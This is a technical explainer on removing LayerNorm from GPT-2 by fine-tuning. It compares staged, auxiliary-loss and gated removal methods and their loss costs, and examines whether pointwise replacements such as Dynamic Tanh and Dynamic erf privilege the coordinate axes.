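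### Replacing the denominator with a constant

The method replaces each token's own standard deviation σ with a fixed number σ̄, an average over many tokens. With D for the diagonal matrix of gains and M for mean subtraction, the layer becomes

DMx/σ̄ + β.

This is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so the next layer can absorb it by replacing its weight matrix W with WDM/σ̄ and adding Wβ to its bias. The mean subtraction can also be folded forward into W, because there is no longer a division that depends on the input between them. After folding, no separate normalization layer remains, and the model's only nonlinear steps are in the attention mechanism and the MLP activation functions.

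Unlike freezing each scale at its recorded value, this alters the result for every token whose σ differs from σ̄.

Removing the denominator also means that any invertible change of basis in the stream, not just a rotation, preserves the model's function. For GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 coordinates, this doubles the number of free parameters in the change of basis from about 295,000 to 590,000. The architecture still doesn't privilege the coordinate axes, but the weights might, since they come from a model trained almost entirely with LayerNorm. The models are public, so someone could check by measuring their kurtosis.

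### Why removing every layer at once fails

When Heimersheim made all the LayerNorm denominators in GPT-2 Small constant at once, the loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20, and further training did not repair the model. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives the correct next token. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the broken model was much worse than guessing.

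One problem is that the first token's residual-stream vector is often close to ten times as long as the others. If a layer divides it by the average for ordinary tokens, the next block receives an input nearly ten times too large.

Errors also accumulate across layers. When a block's faulty output makes the residual stream too long, a fixed denominator no longer corrects the length. The next block's output is then wrong too, and later layers pass the error on because their denominators are also fixed. Baroni and colleagues likewise attribute the failures in their runs to a mismatch between the fixed and actual standard deviations.

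Heimersheim therefore removed the layers in stages while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web pages that GPT-2 was trained on:

1. Train for about 200 steps of 491,520 tokens each, with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Fix the denominators in front of the MLP blocks, one block at a time.
3. Fix those that feed the attention queries and keys.
4. Fix those that feed the attention values.
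5. Fix the one before the unembedding.
6. Remove the special treatment of the first token and of end-of-text markers, which until then have a larger constant of their own.

GPT-2 has only one LayerNorm before each attention block, so steps 3 and 4 split it into two copies. Heimersheim did this because the values were more sensitive to a fixed scale than the queries and keys. This may be because an error in a value's scale goes straight into the residual stream, whereas the softmax turns the attention scores into weights that sum to 1 however large the scores are.

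In the best run, removals were 20 to 30 steps apart for most of the schedule. The loss jumped at each removal and then recovered. The run took 1,200 steps, or about 590 million tokens, and runs of this kind take around two hours on one GPU. A run that disabled most of the LayerNorm layers at step 50 never got below a loss of 3.1, compared with 3.000 for the best run. Spacing the removals as widely as possible avoided the large jumps but gave a slightly higher final loss of 3.006.

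### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL

On GPT-2 Large and XL, the procedure broke down because the gradients exploded. Baroni and colleagues made two main changes. Heimersheim had computed the averages in advance from 16 prompts, but the model's standard deviations drift as it trains, so Baroni and colleagues kept updating them with a running average. They also added an auxiliary loss,

L_aux = λ · average of (σₜ − σ̂)²,

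where σₜ is the standard deviation at position t just before the last LayerNorm, σ̂ is its average over ordinary tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every token had the same standard deviation, the penalty would be zero and a constant denominator would be exact. The auxiliary loss thus trains the model towards a state in which that LayerNorm has little left to do.

Baroni and colleagues also fixed a bug in the 2024 code, which had not properly applied the special treatment of the first token. The procedure was still unstable. Some runs failed within a single step, and the researchers often had to go back to a saved checkpoint.

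The amount of data needed to remove LayerNorm grew slowly with model size. GPT-2 Small needed 300 steps of about half a million tokens each, and GPT-2 XL, with 12 times as many parameters, needed 800. Baroni and colleagues put these amounts at 0.3% to 1% of the original training data. GPU time grew faster, from 1.5 to 26 hours.

### The cost in loss

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers the loss on OpenWebText with or without LayerNorm, so a fair comparison needs a control. Heimersheim's best LayerNorm-free model had a loss of 3.000, lower than the original GPT-2 Small's 3.095 but higher than the 2.966 of a control fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm in place. The gap between the LayerNorm-free model and the control was larger on The Pile (2.900 against 2.850), a more varied dataset that includes computer code and legal documents. Heimersheim roughly estimates that shrinking GPT-2 Small from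 117 million parameters to 93 million would also raise the loss by 0.05.

These are the losses of Baroni and colleagues' models. The last three columns give the increase over the control. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out every sequence that contains a token absent from OpenWebText.

| Model | Control, OpenWebText | No LayerNorm, OpenWebText | Increase, OpenWebText | Increase, The Pile | Increase, filtered Pile |
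|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 127.75 | 0.017 |

A loss increase of 0.067 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 6.5% less probability, and an increase of 0.025 means about 2.5% less. On OpenWebText, loss rises in all four models. It rises less in the three larger models than in GPT-2 Small, but the increase doesn't shrink steadily with size.

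Baroni and colleagues first concluded from results like these that LayerNorm cannot have a substantial role in language modelling. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, adds "Small" to the title and claims only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments show that a network without LayerNorm can do nearly the same job and that a short round of training can turn GPT-2 into one, but not that GPT-2 itself makes no use of LayerNorm. Heimersheim notes that the model doesn't work at all with fixed denominators before fine-tuning, though he takes the ease of the repair as a good sign.

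### Three sequences out of ten thousand

Three of the 10,000 sequences account for the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL's mean loss of 127.75 on The Pile, so their average loss was above 400,000. The model's typical loss was close to the original's.

All three sequences contain tokens or combinations of tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. One is a court ruling with a form feed, the character that starts a new page. Another is computer code indented with tabs. The first tab in the code had a loss of 51, and then the predictions became more normal for a while. Later, losses reached hundreds of thousands and stayed there for most tokens, which suggests that attention was spreading the errors from one token to the next.

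An ordinary GPT-2 can't fail this badly, because its last LayerNorm outputs a vector of length √d (before the gain and bias). If w is a token's unembedding row with the gain folded in, the normalized residual stream can contribute at most √d·‖w‖ to that token's logit. Without this LayerNorm, the logits grow in proportion to the length of the residual stream, and so does the loss on a wrong prediction. LayerNorm limits how much the loss can rise when a block receives unfamiliar input, a benefit that average loss on familiar text doesn't measure.

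Removing LayerNorm doesn't always cause this collapse. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) used another procedure to remove every LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, and the resulting model had a loss of 2.650 on the same test, against 2.467 for the control. In GPT-2 Large, however, the method raised the loss on The Pile by 0.163 even when the last LayerNorm was kept. On the filtered version, the model slightly outperformed the control, so unusual characters can raise the loss even when the logits are bounded.

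### What changes inside the model

Baroni and colleagues hoped that their models would be easier to analyse, and they are for direct logit attribution. The method's average error for attention heads falls from about half the size of the effect in GPT-2 Small to zero in the LayerNorm-free version. The error must be zero there because the logits are a plain sum of the components' contributions. But the method is no better at describing the original GPT-2, where deleting a head rescales everything else, because the new model simply lacks that rescaling.

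Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues measured the reduction in error relative to the control. The average reduction was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

Removing LayerNorm changed the first token's vector the most. In the original GPT-2 Medium, an early attention block lengthens this vector from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network. The auxiliary loss encourages even lengths, but the same change occurred in runs that didn't use it. The fixed denominators are probably enough to explain the change, because a very long vector would now reach each block at its full length.

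Attention to the first token fell much less. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving it at least 30% of their attention, a pattern called an attention sink, dropped from 55% to 45% in GPT-2 Medium. A head can evidently attend strongly to the first token even when that token's vector is not enormous, so attention sinks and enormous first-token vectors are at least partly separable.

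Confidence neurons, which work by lengthening the final residual stream vector, stopped having any effect once LayerNorm was removed. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in every version of GPT-2 Medium, with similar weights. In the original model, setting all three to their average activations lowered the entropy of the predictions by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, doing so changed neither the entropy nor the loss. The effect was also weaker in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning itself accounts for part of the change, for reasons Baroni and colleagues can't explain.

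Without a working mechanism to lower their confidence, the models would likely be overconfident, and GPT-2 Medium was. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.019 to 0.034.

The neurons may not be the whole explanation. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy dropped to the level of the LayerNorm-free model, but its loss was still about 0.06 lower than that model's. They infer that the overconfidence has more complex causes. The figures seem to support a slightly different conclusion, that the missing neurons can account for the extra confidence in GPT-2 Small but not for the higher loss. GPT-2 XL showed hardly any overconfidence without LayerNorm. Its entropy was 2.381, slightly above the control's 2.358, and its calibration error was 0.025,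 compared with 0.022 for the control.

### What the last normalization layer does for training

Kanavalau and colleagues offer another reason why a model without its final normalization might become overconfident. Suppose the logits z are a linear function of the final stream vector x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. How the loss responds when x grows longer without turning depends on

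x · ∇ₓloss = z · (p − e) = Σ pᵢzᵢ − z_correct.

The sum is a weighted average of the logits. If the correct token has the highest logit, this average is lower than z_correct, so the expression is negative and gradient descent makes x longer.

For logits of 5, 3 and 0, with the first token correct, the expression is about −0.27. Doubling the length of x doubles the logits to 10, 6 and 0, which raises the probability of the correct token from 0.88 to 0.98 although the model has learned nothing new about the text. A final normalization layer closes off this route, because its output doesn't change when x grows. (Training could still enlarge the unembedding matrix, but that affects every token alike.)

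Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss evens out the tokens' standard deviations without fixing their overall level, so it doesn't prevent this growth. Kanavalau and colleagues instead penalize the difference between each token's scale and one fixed target, which they record just before removal starts. In small models they trained with no final normalization, the logits grew rapidly without this penalty and much less with it.

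### Fading all the layers out together

Kanavalau and colleagues' procedure also helps to show why removing everything at once had failed. They blend each normalization layer with a fixed rescaling:

g · (γ ⊙ r(x)) + (1 − g) · c · (γ̃ ⊙ x).

Here r(x) is RMSNorm without gains, γ̃ is a second set of gains that starts as a copy of γ, and c is a constant for the layer. The GPT-2 experiments use the equivalent formula for LayerNorm. The gate g has the same value in every layer and declines smoothly from 1 to 0. Heimersheim had suggested gradual blending in 2024, after trying it only briefly.

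They choose c to make the two branches match as closely as possible in squared error when the blending begins. If s is the root mean square of a token's vector and the gains are equal, this gives

c = (average of s) / (average of s²).

Long vectors count for more in this formula. If the first of 1,024 tokens has s = 10 and all the others have s = 1, then c is 0.92, whereas dividing by the plain average would give 0.99.

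This table gives the increase in loss on OpenWebText over the same controls as before:

| Model | Baroni and colleagues | Gate, every LayerNorm removed | Gate, last LayerNorm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Large | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| XL | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.035 |

All the LayerNorm layers can therefore be removed together if the removal is gradual. Heimersheim's first attempts failed because the change was too sudden for the blocks to adapt.

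Baroni and colleagues list the missing normalization, the disabled confidence neurons and the removal procedure as possible sources of the persistent gap. The differences between the columns show that the procedure clearly matters. With the gate, GPT-2 Large loses nothing on this text, while GPT-2 XL loses twice as much as without it. Each entry appears to come from a single run, so the small differences are weak evidence. Still, a gap that depends this much on the method can't directly measure how useful LayerNorm is.

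### RMSNorm and other architectures

Most current models use RMSNorm, for which there is less evidence. Kanavalau and colleagues trained 8-layer RMSNorm models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with six random seeds for each size. They kept the normalization fully active for the first 5% of training and faded it out over the rest.

| Parameters | RMSNorm throughout | Only the last RMSNorm kept | No RMSNorm left |
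|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

The losses varied by no more than about 0.004 between seeds, so seed variation doesn't explain the gap, which shrinks from 1.8% to 0.8% as the models grow. The last figure for 9 million parameters leaves out one run with an unusually high loss. Folding the leftover constants into the weights made the 30-million-parameter model that kept its last RMSNorm generate text 15% to 18% faster.

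RMSNorm and LayerNorm use the same division, so RMSNorm shouldn't in itself be harder to remove. But gradually removing RMSNorm from a tiny model during training is much easier than removing it from a fully trained Llama or Qwen. Kanavalau and colleagues note that they didn't test the large activation outliers found in modern language models. These outliers could make removal harder, because they would reach the next block at full size. They might also make it easier, since an outlier that hardly varies between tokens keeps the denominator nearly constant.

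Baroni and colleagues began adapting their method to the Pythia models, which use LayerNorm, but ran out of time before they published their first results. The slides for their 2026 conference talk still list generalization beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question, along with the causes of instability and overconfidence.

Looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly and feed each output back in as the next input, seem to depend more heavily on the denominator. Buehlmaier (2026), in *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*, argues that LayerNorm keeps this process under control by making the block less sensitive when its activations are large. The Jacobian of the division has the same property because it contains the factor √d/‖x‖, which halves when x doubles in length. At every fixed point that Buehlmaier verified, small disturbances eventually died out. A constant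 denominator would remove this feedback, so the results for GPT-2, which applies each block only once, are a poor guide to looped models.

### Models that never had normalization

A model can also be trained without LayerNorm from the start. Nabeshima did this in 2024 with *TinyModel*, a four-layer transformer with 44 million parameters and ReLU activations. Nabeshima trained it on a version of TinyStories with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, for use in interpretability research, and released it with sparse autoencoders and transcoders trained on it.

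TinyModel was trained without LayerNorm from the start, so there is no original model it needs to resemble, but it can only write children's stories. Heimersheim's 2024 post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* described training a larger model this way as very hard or impossible, based on hearsay that it takes a low learning rate and great care. The Outlier Protected models, which reached 7 billion parameters, suggest that this difficulty can be overcome. However, they still normalize queries and keys, so they retain some of the nonlinearity that makes normalization awkward to analyse.

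### Can the new model stand in for GPT-2?

Heimersheim mainly proposed studying the LayerNorm-free model for its own sake, regardless of how closely it resembles GPT-2, because fully understanding any capable language model would be a major step. He thought the findings might also carry over to GPT-2, since some other interpretability results carry over between related models.

Findings from a LayerNorm-free model may not hold for the original GPT-2. For example, the confidence neurons look the same in both models judging by their weights, but they regulate predictions only in the original. An analyst who studied only the LayerNorm-free model would wrongly conclude that these neurons have no function in GPT-2. Findings that involve the first token's vector may not carry over either. The same is true of findings about how GPT-2 compensates for a deleted head, because part of that compensation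 passes through the final LayerNorm's denominator.

Other computations may well be the same in both models. For instance, a circuit that moves a name from one position to another needs attention and some weight matrices, but does not obviously need the LayerNorm denominator. An analyst can look for such a circuit in the LayerNorm-free model, where direct attributions are exact, and then test it by deleting the same components in GPT-2. Running the test on the control as well would separate differences caused by removing LayerNorm from those that any fine-tuning would cause.

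## Do pointwise replacements for normalization privilege the axes?

Pointwise replacements privilege the axes, because they apply the same curve to each coordinate separately and no weight matrix can undo the effect. The best-known examples are Dynamic Tanh and Dynamic erf. How strongly they favour the axes depends on how many coordinates reach the flat part of the curve. No one appears to have published measurements of whether features line up with the axes in transformers that use these replacements.

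### Dynamic Tanh and Dynamic erf

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained vision, speech and image-generating transformers. For a single token, the points lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides every coordinate by the same number. Tokens with larger values have flatter lines, and in deeper layers the lines of many tokens together form an S-shaped curve much like tanh. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced every normalization layer with

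DyT(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · tanh(αxᵢ) + βᵢ.

Here α is one learned number for the whole layer, and γ and β are the usual gain and bias. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) computes no mean and no denominator. During training, α rose and fell with the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it partly normalizes their scale as a denominator would, but it multiplies every token by the same number.

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm by decoupling the coordinates. The derivative of RMSNorm's output rᵢ with respect to the input xᵢ is (√d/‖x‖)(1 − rᵢ²/d). If one treats √d/‖x‖ as a constant α, the function with this derivative is √d · tanh(αxᵢ/√d). Decoupling makes the result depend on the choice of axes.

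*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared many S-shaped curves and got the best results with the error function, a rescaled cumulative Gaussian distribution. Their layer, Dynamic erf (Derf), computes γᵢ · erf(αxᵢ + s) + βᵢ, where s is one learned shift for the whole layer.

| Model and measure | Normalization | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
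| ViT-Large, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, image quality (FID, lower is better) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| Caduceus, DNA classification accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-2 124M, validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | – |
| LLaMA 70B, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | – |

Language models needed more adjustment than the other models. For the LLaMA models, each trained on 200 billion tokens, Zhu and colleagues added a learned scale after the embedding and tuned the starting value of α. The best starting values were 0.8 before attention and 0.2 elsewhere for the 7B model, and 0.2 before attention and 0.05 elsewhere for the 70B model.

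In all ten models that Chen and colleagues checked, training loss was lowest with normalization and highest with DyT, so Derf's advantage doesn't come from fitting the training data better. They suggest that a fixed curve adapts less to the data and so limits overfitting. Consistent with this, Verma (2026) found in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* that DyT lowered a 64-million-parameter language model's validation loss by 27.3% with only 1 million training tokens, but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million.

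That penalty is hard to reconcile with the LLaMA results. Verma's models were trained on at most about two tokens per parameter, but the 70B LLaMA was trained on only about three and showed no penalty. Differences in tuning may explain part of the discrepancy. Qiu and colleagues also found a higher loss with DyT, along with much smaller outliers.

### Which rotations survive

With α = 1 and no gain or bias, applying tanh to (2, 0) gives (0.96, 0), and rotating that by 45° gives (0.68, 0.68). Rotating first gives (1.41, 1.41), which tanh turns into (0.89, 0.89).

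No later matrix can undo this. A matrix T that did would have to satisfy T tanh(Qx) = tanh(x) for every x. When x is very small, tanh(x) is almost exactly x, so TQx = x and T must be Qᵀ. But Qᵀ turns (0.89, 0.89) into (1.26, 0), whereas the original model had (0.96, 0).

The same argument shows which orthogonal matrices remain. Since T must be Qᵀ, Q has to satisfy tanh(Qx) = Q tanh(x). Let x have the value t at coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. Coordinate i of this equation is then

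tanh(tQᵢⱼ) = Qᵢⱼ tanh(t).

As t grows, the left side approaches 1, −1 or 0, while the right side approaches Qᵢⱼ. Every entry of Q is therefore 1, −1 or 0, so Q can only reorder coordinates and flip signs. (Derf is stricter when s isn't zero, because Q must then flip either all the signs or none.) DyT therefore allows only a finite set of rotations, while RMSNorm without gains allows all of them.

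A DyT model would have to rotate the vector back before each tanh to keep its original function in a rotated stream. The architecture has no weight matrix at that point to absorb the rotation, so this would add a d × d multiplication to every read. The gain and bias still fold into the next matrix because they come after the tanh.

DyT therefore gives the stream an architectural privileged basis, which an ordinary pre-norm RMSNorm model lacks once its gains are folded. Before its gain is applied, RMSNorm puts every vector on a sphere, while DyT puts it inside a cube whose faces are perpendicular to the axes. DyT gives a very long vector a length of 1 if it points along one axis, but √d (64 when d is 4,096) if it is an equal mixture of all of them.

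### How many coordinates saturate?

Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so it hardly favours the axes.

| αx | tanh(αx) | Shortfall from a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.995 | 67% |

If the vector in the example were (0.2, 0), the two orders of operation would differ by only 0.7%, compared with 30% for (2, 0). If every coordinate stayed this small, the whole layer would be nearly linear. An analyst could then fold almost all of it into the next matrix, and nearly any invertible change of basis would be harmless.

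Trained models don't stay in that range. Zhu and colleagues estimated that about 99% of the points in their plots lay on the straight part of the curve, but those plots came from LayerNorm models. In Verma's 64-million-parameter DyT model, |αx| was above 2 for 49% of values after training on 1 million tokens and for 23% with 118 million. Verma describes the model trained on 118 million tokens as nearly linear, which seems too generous. If αx had a Gaussian distribution centered on zero with 23% of its values beyond ±2, more than half would be beyond ±1, where tanh is already 24% smaller in magnitude than its input.

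Training also seems to require a curve that flattens somewhat. When Zhu and colleagues replaced tanh with the identity function, their vision transformers diverged. Chen and colleagues found that the curve doesn't have to level off completely, because a vision transformer still trained with one that grows like ln(x² + 1). It didn't train with one that grows like x^(2/3).

Saturation tends to increase with depth. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) shows that at initialization the mean square q of the stream's coordinates grows in proportion to depth. Normalization compensates by dividing by a larger number, but a tanh with a fixed α doesn't, so the share of coordinates on its steep part falls roughly as 1/√q. Later blocks therefore receive a more axis-dependent copy of the stream.

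Alekseev focuses mainly on stability. The layer's average squared derivative also falls as 1/√q, more slowly than LayerNorm's 1/q, so gradients grow faster from block to block. In tests on vision transformers, Derf models with a smaller α trained stably over a wider range of learning rates and depths.

### When the optimizer causes saturation

Muon has no preferred axes, but combining it with Derf can privilege a model's coordinate axes. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained Llama-style models with 1 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, about 1 billion tokens, using three random seeds for each combination of optimizer and normalizer. Saturation here is the share of last-layer coordinates within 1% of the pointwise function's limit, near the end of one run.

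| Layer | Loss, AdamW | Loss, Muon | Saturation, AdamW | Saturation, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 | – | – |
| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 | 12% | 27% |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 | 10% | 83% |

With AdamW, Derf's loss was 0.31 nats higher than RMSNorm's. With Muon the gap was 0.97 nats, so the Derf model typically gave the correct token only about 38% as much probability as the RMSNorm model did. Training never crashed, so the problem could go unnoticed in a short trial run.

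Weights trained with Muon grew to about 2.2 times the size of those trained with AdamW, which enlarged the residual stream. RMSNorm would have divided by a larger number, but Derf's inputs moved onto the flat part of its curve, where a saturated coordinate passes on little more than its sign. With 83% of coordinates saturated, the next block receives a vector close to a corner of the cube.

Two remedies support this explanation. Starting α at 0.3 instead of 0.5 recovered about 80% of the lost performance, and rescaling most of the input by a running estimate of its standard deviation recovered 84%. That estimate is one number per layer, shared by all tokens, so it does not couple the coordinates.

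Abouzeid concludes that the problem is specific to Derf, since DyT's gap to RMSNorm was smaller with Muon than with AdamW. However, the starting α seems to account for much of the difference between Derf and DyT. Derf started with α = 0.5 everywhere, while DyT started with 0.5 before attention and 0.3 before the MLP blocks. With a starting α of 0.3, Derf had a gap of 0.19 nats under Muon, slightly smaller than DyT's 0.22. Halving Muon's learning rate also reduced Derf's gap, from 0.95 to 0.28 nats in a single run. The curve's shape probably contributes too, since erf reaches 99% of its limit at an input of 1.82 and tanh only at 2.65.

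### Do features follow the axes?

The closest evidence comes from small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained them on images using gradient descent with momentum, an optimizer that has no preferred axes, and applied tanh along directions that differed from the coordinate axes. After training, the activations clustered around those directions rather than the coordinate axes.

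In a second study, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared elementwise tanh with a version that shortens the whole vector,

x · tanh(‖x‖)/‖x‖.

Elementwise tanh and a version that applies tanh to a vector's length while keeping its direction agree exactly for vectors along an axis, but only the second is rotation equivariant. With elementwise tanh, representations tended to form separate clusters arranged around the axes, while with the equivariant version they tended to stay continuous. Elementwise tanh can therefore organize representations around its axes without any contribution from Adam. But these networks had no attention and no residual stream, so the result may not apply to DyT transformers.

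It isn't obvious what a DyT transformer would gain from aligning features with the axes. Suppose a feature has size 30 after multiplication by α. If it lies along one axis, tanh reduces it to 1, almost the same output as for a feature of size 10. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 axes, each coordinate is 0.47, which tanh reduces to 0.44, so the output has length 28. This favours spreading large features out. But features that share coordinates distort each other when those coordinates saturate, which favours keeping them on separate axes.

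Kurtosis would be a poor test because DyT reduces the largest activations, so kurtosis could be low even if features aligned strongly with the axes. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also reports this reduction in a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A better experiment would train a DyT transformer with a fixed random rotation before each tanh and its inverse afterwards, using an optimizer without preferred axes. If features aligned with the rotated axes, the tanh would be responsible.

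### What an analyst gains and loses

Under DyT, each output coordinate depends only on the same coordinate of the stream, so the Jacobian is diagonal, with entries αγᵢ(1 − tanh²(αxᵢ)). In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm with DyT in a 216,000-parameter model because of this diagonal Jacobian. They wanted to train sparse autoencoders whose features have few connections across an MLP block, which requires computing the block's Jacobian repeatedly. For GPT-2 Small with 1,024 tokens, LayerNorm's Jacobian would have about 600 million entries, while DyT's diagonal has fewer than 800,000.

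The saving may matter less than it seems, because a program can apply LayerNorm's Jacobian with a few vector operations and never store the full matrix. Apart from the gain, the Jacobian only removes a vector's components along two directions and rescales the rest.

DyT also doesn't make the contributions of different components independent. Suppose two attention heads write 1 and 2 to the same coordinate, with α = 1. Their sum gives tanh(3) = 0.995. Deleting the first head leaves tanh(2) = 0.964, so the output falls by only 0.03 even though that head supplied a third of the input. An analyst can still freeze the ratio tanh(αxᵢ)/xᵢ and divide the output among the heads in proportion to their inputs, but this requires a separate frozen number for each coordinate instead of one for the whole vector. Most components write to many coordinates, so these overlaps would be common unless the model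 keeps its features on separate axes.

Replacing normalization with a pointwise tanh uncouples the coordinates, but the analyst can no longer rotate the stream freely. Methods that rotate an RMSNorm model's stream without extra computation, such as those for shrinking or averaging models, would need an extra matrix before every tanh.

No nonlinear layer can be both rotation-equivariant and pointwise. A rotation-equivariant layer must have the form c(‖x‖)·x. If output coordinate i depends only on xᵢ, then c can't change when the other coordinates change ‖x‖, so c must be constant and the layer must be linear. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 models, leaving a linear layer of this kind, which neither couples the coordinates nor privileges a basis.
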